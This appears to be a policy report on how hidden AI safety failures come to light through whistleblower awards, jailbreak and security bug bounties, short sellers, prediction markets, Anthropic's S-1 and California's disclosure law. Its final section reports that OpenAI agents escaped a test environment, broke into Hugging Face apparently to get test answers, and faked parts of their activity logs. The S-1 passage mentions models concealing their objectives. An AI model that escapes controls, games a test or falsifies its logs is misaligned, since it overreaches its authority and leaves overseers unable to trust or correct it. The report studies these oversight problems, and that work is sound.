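| Agency acts in 80 percent of cases and chance of retaliation halves | $1.04 million | $600,000 | Yes |
| Award rises to $12 million | $2.6 million | $1.2 million | Yes |

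A large enough award can make up for a weak agency and poor protection, at least for someone willing to gamble. The SEC has paid awards that large, but California's penalties could not fund them. With small awards, a better agency and stronger protection matter much more. In the fifth case, the employee would report even with no award because, as a matter of conscience, they value a good chance of stopping the danger at $800,000.

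The SEC also has advantages besides its awards: it employs lawyers and accountants, can demand documents and has a long list of violations to enforce. Even so, Beri and Baker cite criticism that it relies on only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI agency would probably receive fewer tips, but its staff would have to understand training logs and safety tests well enough to recognise a serious one.

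California has no such agency. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a developer change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee with proof of a lawful but dangerous plan could therefore follow the rules for reporting it, keep their job and still see nothing happen.

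The evidence supports awards for insiders who can show that a developer broke a rule, provided the penalties are large. The records of the SEC and False Claims Act programmes don't show that money would be enough where no rule applies, because both programmes give the insider's evidence to officials or courts that can act on it. A private fund could pay more than California, but it would still have to find someone with the power to stop the danger.

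California could check which obstacle matters most. Large developers must already tell their boards what employees report through the internal channel. The state could ask for yearly totals of these reports and compare them with the number that reach the attorney general. If many serious internal reports went unresolved and employees still rarely went to the state, legislators could survey them anonymously about whether they feared losing their shares or expected the state to do nothing.

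## Can bug bounties find safety failures in AI models?

An outside bug hunter has no job or shares at the company to lose, and often needs only an ordinary user account to start looking. Netscape, which made an early web browser, began paying outsiders who reported bugs in its software in 1995, and many large technology companies now do the same. Their programmes have produced good data on what companies get for this spending. AI developers also offer bounties, mostly to secure their websites and apps, and on a smaller scale to test how their models behave.

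### How a bounty works

A typical software bounty has seven steps:

1. The company publishes a scope, which lists the products people may test, the kinds of flaw it will pay for and the maximum reward for each.
2. It promises not to sue hunters who follow the rules. Without that permission, breaking into a company's systems may be a crime even if the intruder means to help.
3. The hunter looks for a flaw, taking care not to damage the service or read other people's data.
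4. The hunter sends the company a private report with instructions for reproducing the flaw.
5. The company's engineers triage the report: they check that the flaw is real and new, and judge how much harm it could do.
6. The company pays the first person to report the flaw. Anyone who finds it later gets nothing.
7. Engineers fix the flaw, and the company may then let the hunter publish it. Some programmes forbid publication altogether.

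The legal promise affects which flaws hunters report. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites a survey of 1,698 leading hunters on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other companies. Nearly a quarter had not reported a flaw they found because the company had no policy for receiving reports and they feared legal trouble.

Triage takes a lot of work. Most reports Google receives don't lead to any product bug, as Wang, Banchio and colleagues explain in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). A company can reduce the load by inviting selected hunters instead of admitting everyone. Public programmes on HackerOne attract 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones, but receive roughly ten times as many invalid reports.

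### What the money buys

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the bounties for two web browsers over three years. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, while Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox. Mozilla paid a fixed amount for each flaw, whereas Google paid little for most flaws and a lot for the best ones.

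Network Computing quotes their estimate that Chrome's rewards cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, when one engineer on a browser security team cost about $500. That is cheap, though it leaves out the cost of the staff who had to read the reports. Bounty hunters found only 28 percent of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 percent of those in Firefox's, and the companies' own staff and other researchers found the rest.

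Raising all bounties slightly brings in few extra reports. Using HackerOne's records from 2014 to 2020, Sridhar and Ng estimated that a 10 percent higher bounty yields only 1 to 2 percent more valid reports. They think many bug hunters work for experience, reputation or the public good. But they couldn't measure how serious each flaw was, and they suspect that the best hunters care more about money than the average hunter does.

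Google later tested something close to this in July 2024, when it raised the top reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, found that the total number of bugs responded about as weakly as Sridhar and Ng had estimated. The number in the most important systems rose much more, from 6 in the 18 months before the change to 20 in the 6 months after it. Google spent about $53,000 more a month on these bugs on average and received three more a month, at a cost of about $17,600 per extra bug.

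Twenty-six bugs is a small sample, and Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products that October, which may have attracted some hunters. Still, two Google programmes that kept their old rewards saw no significant change. Experienced hunters turned to harder targets, and a few very productive newcomers joined. If AI bounties work the same way, a sponsor who wants to find safety failures that are hard to detect should offer large prizes for those and leave the other rewards unchanged.

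Bounties also find fewer flaws as they age, because hunters take the easy ones first. On HackerOne, where the typical programme received four valid reports a month, older programmes received about 2.6 fewer than newer ones. AI bounties may suffer less from this decline, since developers release new models every few months and each one can fail in new ways.

### The flood of AI-written reports

The best-documented case of AI's effect on bug bounties is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in billions of phones, cars and computers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes the experience on his blog, in posts such as *The pressure*. Between April 2019 and January 2026, curl's bounty uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid bug hunters more than $100,000. In the early years, more than 15 percent of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 fewer than 5 percent did, as people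 sent in flaws that their AI tools had made up.

Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little, according to the Linux news site LWN. He also considered charging an entry fee, but thought it would be hard to run internationally and would keep out some people with real findings. On January 31, 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

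Then the reports got better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that from March they arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16 percent were real vulnerabilities. Almost everyone submitting them was still using AI. Soon curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them. The vulnerabilities were minor; the last high-severity one in curl dated from October 2023.

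The number of useful reports rose after curl stopped paying for them, which is awkward for supporters of bounties. The AI tools were improving at the same time, so nobody knows how many more reports a reward would have brought. Curl is also unusually easy to search, since anyone can download its code and give it to an AI tool, whereas the leading AI developers keep the inner workings of their best models secret.

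Other programmes closed or changed their terms:

- The Internet Bug Bounty, which several software companies fund together and which had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions in late March 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that it had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. HackerOne, which runs it, was worried about the balance between finding flaws and fixing them.
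- Node.js, a widely used programming tool, paused its bounty for lack of funding. It also introduced a reputation requirement for people who report flaws through HackerOne.
- Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments and now accepts only reports that a person has checked by hand, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.
- GitHub, where programmers store and share code, now has separate public and private bounties, as Hale reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (July 2026).
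- Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a surge of invalid AI-written ones, as Markovic reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (October 2026). It had complained about invented bugs in March, Keverenge notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026).

The cost of triage explains much of this. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs two hours to check a report. If 15 percent of reports are real, the company spends about $1,330 on checking per real flaw. If 5 percent are real, it spends $4,000, which is more than the average bounty in either browser programme.

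A reputation requirement reduces the cost of triage, but it can also shut out newcomers, who found many of the extra bugs after Google raised its rewards. Triage can be even more expensive for AI models. An engineer can confirm that a model answered a question about a pathogen, but may need a biologist to judge whether the answer would help anyone make a weapon.

### What AI developers pay for

Bug bounties can cover two kinds of failure in an AI product. Someone may break into the software around the model and, for example, read other customers' conversations. Or the software may work as intended while the model does something harmful, such as helping to plan an attack. Developers mostly treat the first as a security problem and the second as a safety problem, and they offer much larger rewards for finding security problems.

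| Bounty | What it pays for | Top prize, with date announced | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses (November 2026) | The public |
| OpenAI, biological risks | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5 | $25,000 (August 2025) | Vetted applicants and invited specialists |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that give help with weapons | $25,000 (May 2025) | Invited hunters |
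| Google, AI products | Attacks that hijack an AI product or leak data | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses (October 2025) | The public |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws in its AI assistant | $30,000 (February 2025) | The public |

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question on a subject. It is worth more to an attacker than a trick that works once, so developers pay more for it.

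OpenAI raised its security prizes about fourfold in November 2026 (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*). A critical flaw now earns up to $30,000, and only an exceptional one earns $100,000. Bonuses for good reports, loyalty and special campaigns make up the rest of the maximum payout. OpenAI also plans to have researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, use OpenAI's models to attack its systems, so AI may take over some of the searching that the company now pays bounty hunters to do.

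Developers can leave a lot out of their bounties. Google's AI bounty defines four kinds of prompt attack but pays for only three, and it sends complaints about harmful content to a separate channel. OpenAI's public safety bounty likewise excludes jailbreaks. There are fair reasons for these exclusions, since jailbreaks are common, many do little harm, and paying for every rude answer would soon use up a company's budget. But they leave the public having to trust each company to decide which failures matter.

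Anthropic reports that in its first test of a new safeguard, 183 invited people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past it, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, the company opened a newer version to the public for about a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The two rounds show that a private round with no winners is poor evidence that a safeguard will hold. They don't show whether a public bounty works better than a private one, because the newer version was also meant to refuse fewer harmless questions. Anthropic spent only about $160 per participant to learn that people could defeat a safeguard it meant to rely on.

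Google said in October 2025 that it had paid more than $430,000 over about two years for reports of flaws in its AI products. Most of that money was for security problems, so the figure is of little use for learning about dangerous model behaviour.

A smaller experiment came closer to replacing a disclosure rule. *To Err Is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes an August 2024 event in which 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Hackers earned money by showing that the model's public documentation was wrong or incomplete, and a panel from the institute decided what to change. The bounty therefore produced better public documentation as well as private bug reports. A frontier developer could offer a similar bounty on its system cards, but it would be paying people to show that its own safety claims were incomplete.

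### Reporting a flaw that several developers share

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. In software, public bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University help a researcher warn every company that a flaw affects. AI researchers mostly have to do this themselves.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and their categories of flaws differed. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Some researchers instead post their jailbreaks on social media, where anyone can copy them.

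All three developers' security channels allow public disclosure in principle. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same weakness. One company may therefore pay for a report and fix the flaw while other companies' models still have it.

Longpre and colleagues propose a shared form for reporting flaws. A researcher fills in as few as six fields, chooses which developers, databases and public bodies should receive the report, and sends it to all of them at once. Follow-up questions depend on the type of flaw, and the system doesn't need to store anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the design. The form would save researchers a lot of repeated work, but it can't make a company reply, and Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads people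 to report more flaws or companies to fix them sooner.

In an earlier paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and another group of researchers asked for more from developers: programmes that accept all kinds of flaws, legal protection for testers who follow agreed rules, and a central body to pass on reports. Bounties meet part of the first request. Legal protection and a central body would help even researchers who don't want money.

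### Legal risk

American testers have some protection from prosecution. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith research into security flaws. The policy may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages delusions, because that may not count as a security flaw. It also doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing the tester's account.

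A bounty can remove much of this risk by giving researchers permission in advance, but only for work within its scope. A researcher who studies a danger the company left out gets neither the protection nor the prize. A narrow scope can therefore discourage unpaid research too.

Some testing is legally risky even with a company's permission. Longpre and colleagues warn that when an image model produces child sexual abuse material, possessing the evidence can be a crime, and that few reporting systems explain what a tester should do. Only legislators can create an exception for such cases.

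### Flaws that are hard to reproduce

When an engineer repeats the steps in a software report, the program will usually fail again in the same way. A model may fail only occasionally. Suppose an AI agent deletes a file it should have kept in one task out of every 200. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − 1/200)^n

If the engineer repeats the task 20 times, the chance of seeing the agent delete a file is only about 10 percent, so an honest report will probably look false. The engineer would need about 600 attempts for a 95 percent chance. Yet if customers give the agent 100,000 such tasks a day, it will delete about 500 files.

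Model failures are also harder to repair than software bugs. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of code and check that the problem has gone, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model, which can make the failure rarer without ending it and can change other behaviour. To be 95 percent confident that the agent now deletes files in fewer than one task in 1,000, the engineer would need about 3,000 attempts with no failures.

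A sponsor could, for example, pay for any harmful action that occurs in at least 5 of 100 attempts, and let hunters submit the full record of their tests. These terms would exclude rarer failures, which may be the ones that the developer's own tests have missed. The developer can also find rare failures more easily than a hunter can, because it can search millions of real conversations, while a hunter has to pay for each attempt.

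Bounty hunters can test an unreleased model only if the company invites them, and the company decides who takes part, how long they have and what they may say afterwards. OpenAI's biological bug bounty covered a released model, but participants still had to sign an agreement that kept their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential. It is even harder for hunters to see incident logs or learn which tests a company skipped.

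### Would an independent sponsor end the secrecy?

A sponsor that doesn't sell the model has less reason to hide its flaws. Mozilla already runs such a bounty, 0DIN, which takes reports about any company's AI system. A larger fund could pool money from several developers, charities or the state.

The fund could publish findings on a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center normally makes software flaws public 45 days after it first tries to contact the company, whether or not a fix is ready. For a dangerous jailbreak, the fund would have to leave out the method, but it could still publish the model's name, the kind of harm, and the dates of the report and any fix. That is enough for customers and regulators to see how a developer responds.

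A pooled fund can stop paying rewards. The Internet Bug Bounty depended on a group of software companies, and open-source projects lost their rewards when it paused. Developers that paid into an AI fund could withdraw if its findings embarrassed them. The fund would also have to pay for checking reports, and perhaps for repairs. The Internet Bug Bounty set aside only 20 percent of its payouts for fixing flaws, which was too little once AI tools were finding so many.

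Governments have successfully run bounties on their own systems. In 2016, the Pentagon invited outsiders to attack some of its public websites, received 138 valid reports and paid about $75,000 for them. But the Pentagon could give permission and order repairs because it owned the websites. To test a private company's model, a government would have to rely on ordinary accounts, which the company could close, or pass a law that guaranteed access.

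Government funding might not lead to openness either. American intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so they can use them for spying, and they might also want to keep secret a way of hijacking a rival's AI agents. A body with a legal duty to publish would be a better sponsor than a security agency.

An independent bounty could even reveal a few internal records, because the sponsor could ask when the developer first recorded each reported flaw and publish the dates. A developer that runs its own bounty has a reason to admit that it already knew about a flaw, since it doesn't have to pay for duplicates. If someone else were paying, it would have a reason to call the flaw new, to avoid questions about why it had stayed silent. It would also be free to refuse to give a date unless the law required a truthful answer.

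## What short sellers and prediction markets reveal

Short sellers don't depend on a sponsor, as bounty hunters do, and the company they are investigating can't limit which faults they look for.

### How a hidden fact moves a price

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and an analyst discovers that its main product doesn't work, so the shares are worth only $70. The analyst borrows shares and sells them. Other traders notice the selling and offer less, so the price drifts down to $90 before the analyst publishes the evidence. The price then falls to $70, and the analyst buys the shares back. The public can infer from the early fall only that something may be wrong, and needs the published evidence to learn what it is.

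*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why prices can't reflect all information. If they did, traders who paid for research would earn nothing from it and would stop doing it, and prices would no longer reflect what such research finds. Prices therefore reflect only part of what informed traders know, and those traders cover the cost of their research by trading on the rest.

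Suppose the research costs each analyst $2 million and the trade earns $5 million in total. Two rival analysts who split that profit can cover their costs, but three can't. If the fact would move the price by only a few cents, nobody looks for it, however much it matters to people who own no shares.

### What short sellers have found

*Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) studied companies that had misrepresented their financial statements. Short selling in these companies rose steadily over the 19 months before the public found out, particularly when the misconduct was severe. Where there was more short selling, the public found out sooner and the false accounts inflated the share price less. Short sellers were clearly identifying companies that had misrepresented their finances, though they may partly have picked ones that were about to be caught anyway.

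Short sellers' skill extends beyond detecting fraud. *Which Shorts Are Informed?* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2008) found that on the New York Stock Exchange between 2000 and 2004, heavily shorted shares did worse than lightly shorted ones by 1.16 percent over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for risk.

One well-known case resembles a false safety claim. In September 2020 the short seller Hindenburg Research reported that the electric truck maker Nikola had filmed a truck rolling down a hill to make it look as if it were driving under its own power. A jury convicted Nikola's founder of fraud in 2022, though President Trump later pardoned him.

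Short sellers might also discourage misconduct. From 2005 to 2007, the SEC let traders short about a third of the stocks in a large index without the usual price test, which restricted short sales while a price was falling. In a 2016 paper, summarized by Huang's university (HKUST, 2017), Vivian Fang, Allen Huang and Jonathan Karpoff used this pilot as a randomized experiment. They found that companies in the pilot manipulated their earnings less while it lasted and returned to earlier levels when it ended. These companies were also more likely to be caught for frauds that had begun before the pilot.

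But dozens of other researchers used the same pilot to study different outcomes. If 100 teams each test an outcome that the pilot didn't affect, about five will find a "significant" effect by chance. In *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2023), Davidson Heath and colleagues corrected for this and concluded that many published findings from the pilot may be false. Bernard Black and colleagues found no evidence that the pilot increased short selling or frightened managers, so it is hard to see how the pilot could have changed their accounting. The evidence that short sellers detect fraud is therefore much better than the evidence that they deter it.

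### False attacks and legal risk

Short sellers can also profit by spreading false information. *Short and Distort*, by Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts, examines 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on companies published between 2010 and 2017. On average, the target's share price fell and then sharply recovered, which suggests that many of the attacks misled investors. Mitts estimates the total mispricing at more than $20 billion. He also compares writing styles and finds that authors who had lost their credibility came back under new names.

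AI developers would be easy targets for forged leaks, because outsiders can't check a test log from an unreleased model the way they can check whether a truck drives. To profit, a forger would need investors to believe the log for only a day or two.

Prosecutors have brought cases over suspected abuses. In July 2024, the Justice Department and the SEC charged Andrew Left, who published as Citron Research, with misleading investors. Prosecutors alleged that he made at least $16 million by announcing price targets and then quickly trading the other way. Left denied wrongdoing. Such cases also worry honest short sellers, who normally close at least part of a position soon after they publish and don't know when this becomes a crime.

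Regulators can also side with the wrong party. In February 2019, after newspaper reports of fraud at the German payments company Wirecard, the country's financial regulator banned new short positions in the company's shares for two months. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist.

### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

An outside analyst has to spend money to find a fact that an employee already knows. Henry Manne, an American legal scholar, therefore defended insider trading in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966), arguing that insiders' trades push a share price towards its correct level before the company announces anything, and that the profits reward people who create valuable news. Under his approach, an engineer who saw an alarming test result could short the company's shares, and the price would fall without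 anyone leaking a document.

A share price can show that something has changed without showing what. In November 1963, Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled into a rich body of ore in Ontario. Some of its managers and staff bought shares before the company announced the discovery in April 1964, and over those months the price rose from about $17 to about $30. Investors could see the price rise, but most didn't know about the ore.

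Insiders can also profit from delaying disclosure. Suppose an engineer can short 10,000 shares a day without attracting attention, and the news will cut the share price by $10. The engineer would earn $100,000 by revealing the news after one day, but $2 million by waiting 20 trading days. If the news is that a model is dangerous, the public faces the risk for those extra weeks.

Worse, an engineer who has shorted the company's shares may profit from the harm itself, and so has a reason to leave a fault unrepaired or even to cause one. Dennis Carlton and Daniel Fischel replied in 1983 that managers work in teams, so one person can't easily damage a company without colleagues noticing. Their argument is fair for a factory but weaker for an AI developer where only three people may have seen a log.

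The SEC can cut a whistleblower's award for delay or involvement in the misconduct, but a market pays without asking what the trader did.

### Bets by staff at AI companies

Prediction markets let people trade on companies that have no listed shares. A contract might pay $1 if OpenAI releases a product by the end of the month. If it trades at 20 cents, traders think the chance is roughly 20 percent. An employee who knows the product will launch in time can buy the contract at that price, and the buying pushes the price up. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi, two large prediction markets, courted people with inside information and called those people's bets a useful "signal".

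Staff at AI companies seem to have traded this way. OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report recounted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or say what the bets were about. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Unusual Whales looked at signs such as account age and bet size, so some of these traders may simply have guessed well.

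In the clearest example, thirteen new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser, according to Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*. If insiders placed those bets, the public got a day or two's warning of a product launch. The public learned nothing about safety from what was reported about any of these trades.

Authorities and prediction markets are now trying to stop insider bets. In June 2026, federal authorities charged a Google employee who had allegedly used company data to win more than $1 million on Polymarket (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*). Kalshi suspended an editor of MrBeast's YouTube videos for two years and fined him $20,000 after about $4,000 of suspiciously successful trades, and his employer fired him (AP, 2026). By August, Kalshi had tightened its policing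 further (Hong, 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). The people who know most about an AI developer's safety record could therefore be fired, and perhaps imprisoned, for trading on it.

Supporters of these markets can point out that insiders have revealed bigger secrets than a browser. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes bets that exposed military plans. Bets can evidently reveal facts that powerful organisations want to hide, but they do so even when this doesn't make the public safer.

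Safety incidents create a further problem for prediction markets, because contracts have to be settled on public information and an incident may never become public. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a developer publicly confirms by December 31 that one of its models escaped its controls, and it trades at 10 cents. An employee knows that an escape happened but thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that the developer will admit it by then. The contract is worth only 5 cents to the employee, who therefore bets against it. The price falls, and outsiders conclude that an escape has become less likely.

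A launch date doesn't have this problem, since the public eventually sees the product. For a hidden incident, traders need a reliable public record, and a legal duty to report is the most obvious way to create one. California's yearly summaries couldn't settle this contract because they won't name the developers.

### What Anthropic told investors

Until 2026, short sellers could bet against frontier developers mostly by shorting companies such as Google or Meta, whose shares depend on many other products. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and began trading on November 19. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company sold its shares at that price, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027.

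Anthropic had to describe the main risks to investors before it could list. It spent about 94 pages on them, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that autonomous systems could do harm at scale without human intervention. It also disclosed several points that bear directly on hidden safety facts:

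- Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model (one with aims its developer didn't intend) could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into its systems.
- The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".
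- The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These are useful admissions, and the second is more specific than most warnings in such documents. But most of the passages Nolan quotes describe what could happen. An investor also needs to know how often a model has got around a safeguard and how serious each case was.

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 is so long that the important parts are hard to find. It has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. A long list of warnings also helps a company defend itself if investors sue.

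A listing does make false reassurance riskier for a developer. Before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI, a small news site, noted that the company's officers and directors would have to sign it. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described misuse of its users' data as merely possible when it knew the misuse had already happened. A listed AI developer that wrote "our models could escape our controls" after one had done so might face a similar case. But the SEC would have to show that the omission mattered to investors, which is harder when the danger falls on other people.

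### Would the share price react?

Anthropic's listing was a rough test of how investors respond to a safety warning. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He added that current models posed little risk. Two months later, investors paid more for the shares than the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first suggested. They may have disagreed with him, or already known his view. But even an investor who believed him would have had little reason to short the shares, because they could not collect any winnings if everyone died.

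Smaller disasters may barely move a developer's share price, because the developer may bear little of the harm. Suppose a flaw is likely to do $1 billion of harm to strangers, and Anthropic expects to bear 2 percent of it in lawsuits and lost sales. That $20 million loss is about a tenth of a cent per share. The table shows how large a position a short seller would need to earn $1 million from a fact, assuming the company is worth $1.5 trillion and borrowing shares costs nothing.

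| Expected cost to the company | Fall in the share price | Short position needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.0013% | $75 billion |
| $2 billion | 0.13% | $750 million |
| $20 billion | 1.3% | $75 million |
| $200 billion | 13% | $7.5 million |

In the first case, the trader would have to short almost as many shares as Anthropic sold in its whole offering. Even the effect of a $20 billion problem could be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that the shares fell more than 10 percent on their second day, during a wider sell-off in AI companies. By December 2 they had risen 34 percent in a week, and Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, was watching for sales by insiders as the limits on their selling expired. Those sales would be hard to interpret, because a researcher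 might sell out of fear or to buy a house.

A short seller who published proof of a danger could also lose money, because the share price might rise. Proof that a model can break into well-defended networks is alarming, but it also shows that the model is very capable, and some investors may want to buy more shares in the company that built it.

Even if the price did fall, public shareholders couldn't force a change. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share. Their control may protect safety work from investors who want faster profits, but it also lets managers ignore investors alarmed by poor safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for shares because the company must by law balance their interests against a public benefit.

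The founders still have reasons to care about the share price. They pay staff partly in shares, and Ortutay reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise that money. Short sellers could therefore put pressure on the company, at least over dangers that threatened its sales.

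### Traders depend on filings

Short sellers get many of their ideas from documents that companies have to publish. *How Are Shorts Informed?* (Engelberg, Reed and Ringgenberg, 2012) finds that much of their advantage comes from analysing public news better than other traders do. They also have some private information. *What do short sellers know?* (Boehmer, Jones and colleagues, 2020) finds that short sellers anticipate news about earnings and analysts' forecasts. But companies report earnings on a regular schedule largely because the law requires them to.

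The frauds that Karpoff and Lou studied also depended on mandatory disclosure, since the companies had lied in their financial statements. A short seller could compare reported sales with the number of trucks leaving a warehouse, but counting trucks would not have exposed a fraud if the company had published no sales figure. Similarly, a trader who hears from a former employee that a developer skipped a weapons test can expose a broken commitment only if the developer has published that commitment.

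Abolishing disclosure duties would therefore leave short sellers with less to check. To make better use of short sellers, Congress could instead require listed AI developers to announce serious safety incidents promptly, just as listed mine owners must already tell investors about imminent danger orders. The requirement would not cover OpenAI until it listed.

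## What AI disclosure laws and audits have brought out so far

California has required OpenAI to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, even though the company has no listed shares. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's obligations for AI developers since August. By early December, one well-documented case had tested the two sets of rules, and most of what the public learned about it did not come through either of them.

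### How the public learned of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a closed environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Hugging Face noticed the intruder on its own systems and stopped it. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. The attack took place on July 11, and OpenAI confirmed to Hugging Face that its models were responsible only about ten days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI (2026) says that its security team also discovered the unusual activity, but that Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two companies spoke.

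On July 21, OpenAI publicly named its models as the source of the Hugging Face breach. A day earlier, it had disclosed a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Security researchers and executives across the industry put heavy pressure on the company to publish more, according to Fortune (2026). On July 28, OpenAI added that its models had got into accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and into a few more during other tests.

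| When | What became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An unknown AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| July 20 | An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped and posted to GitHub | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI's models had carried out the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| July 28 | The models had also used accounts on other services | OpenAI |
| Within days | Agents at Anthropic and Meta had broken out in similar ways | The two companies |
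| Late August | What OpenAI's agents did over 18 days | METR and Redwood Research |
| Early September | Agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters, which linked them to OpenAI |

California's law required none of these disclosures. The first came from the victim, Hugging Face, and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent once Hugging Face was looking for the attacker. The German case stayed hidden for more than three months, until journalists found it.

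OpenAI also decided how much outsiders could examine. It gave access to METR, the outside evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they could study only the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The two groups also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded.

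Those limits matter because they affect the questions people most wanted answered. A few days after OpenAI named its models, Arnold and Llerena (2026) listed the open questions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Some were about the models, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, and others were about the company, such as how long it took to notice and whether it had seen earlier warnings. From the outside review, the public learned a lot about the models but much less about the company. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records and got little.

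### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The breach caused none of these, so only the fourth kind, which covers deceptive models, could apply. Arnold and Llerena break that clause into three conditions, all of which must hold.

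1. The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that they had faked parts of their own activity logs, so this condition now looks much easier to meet.
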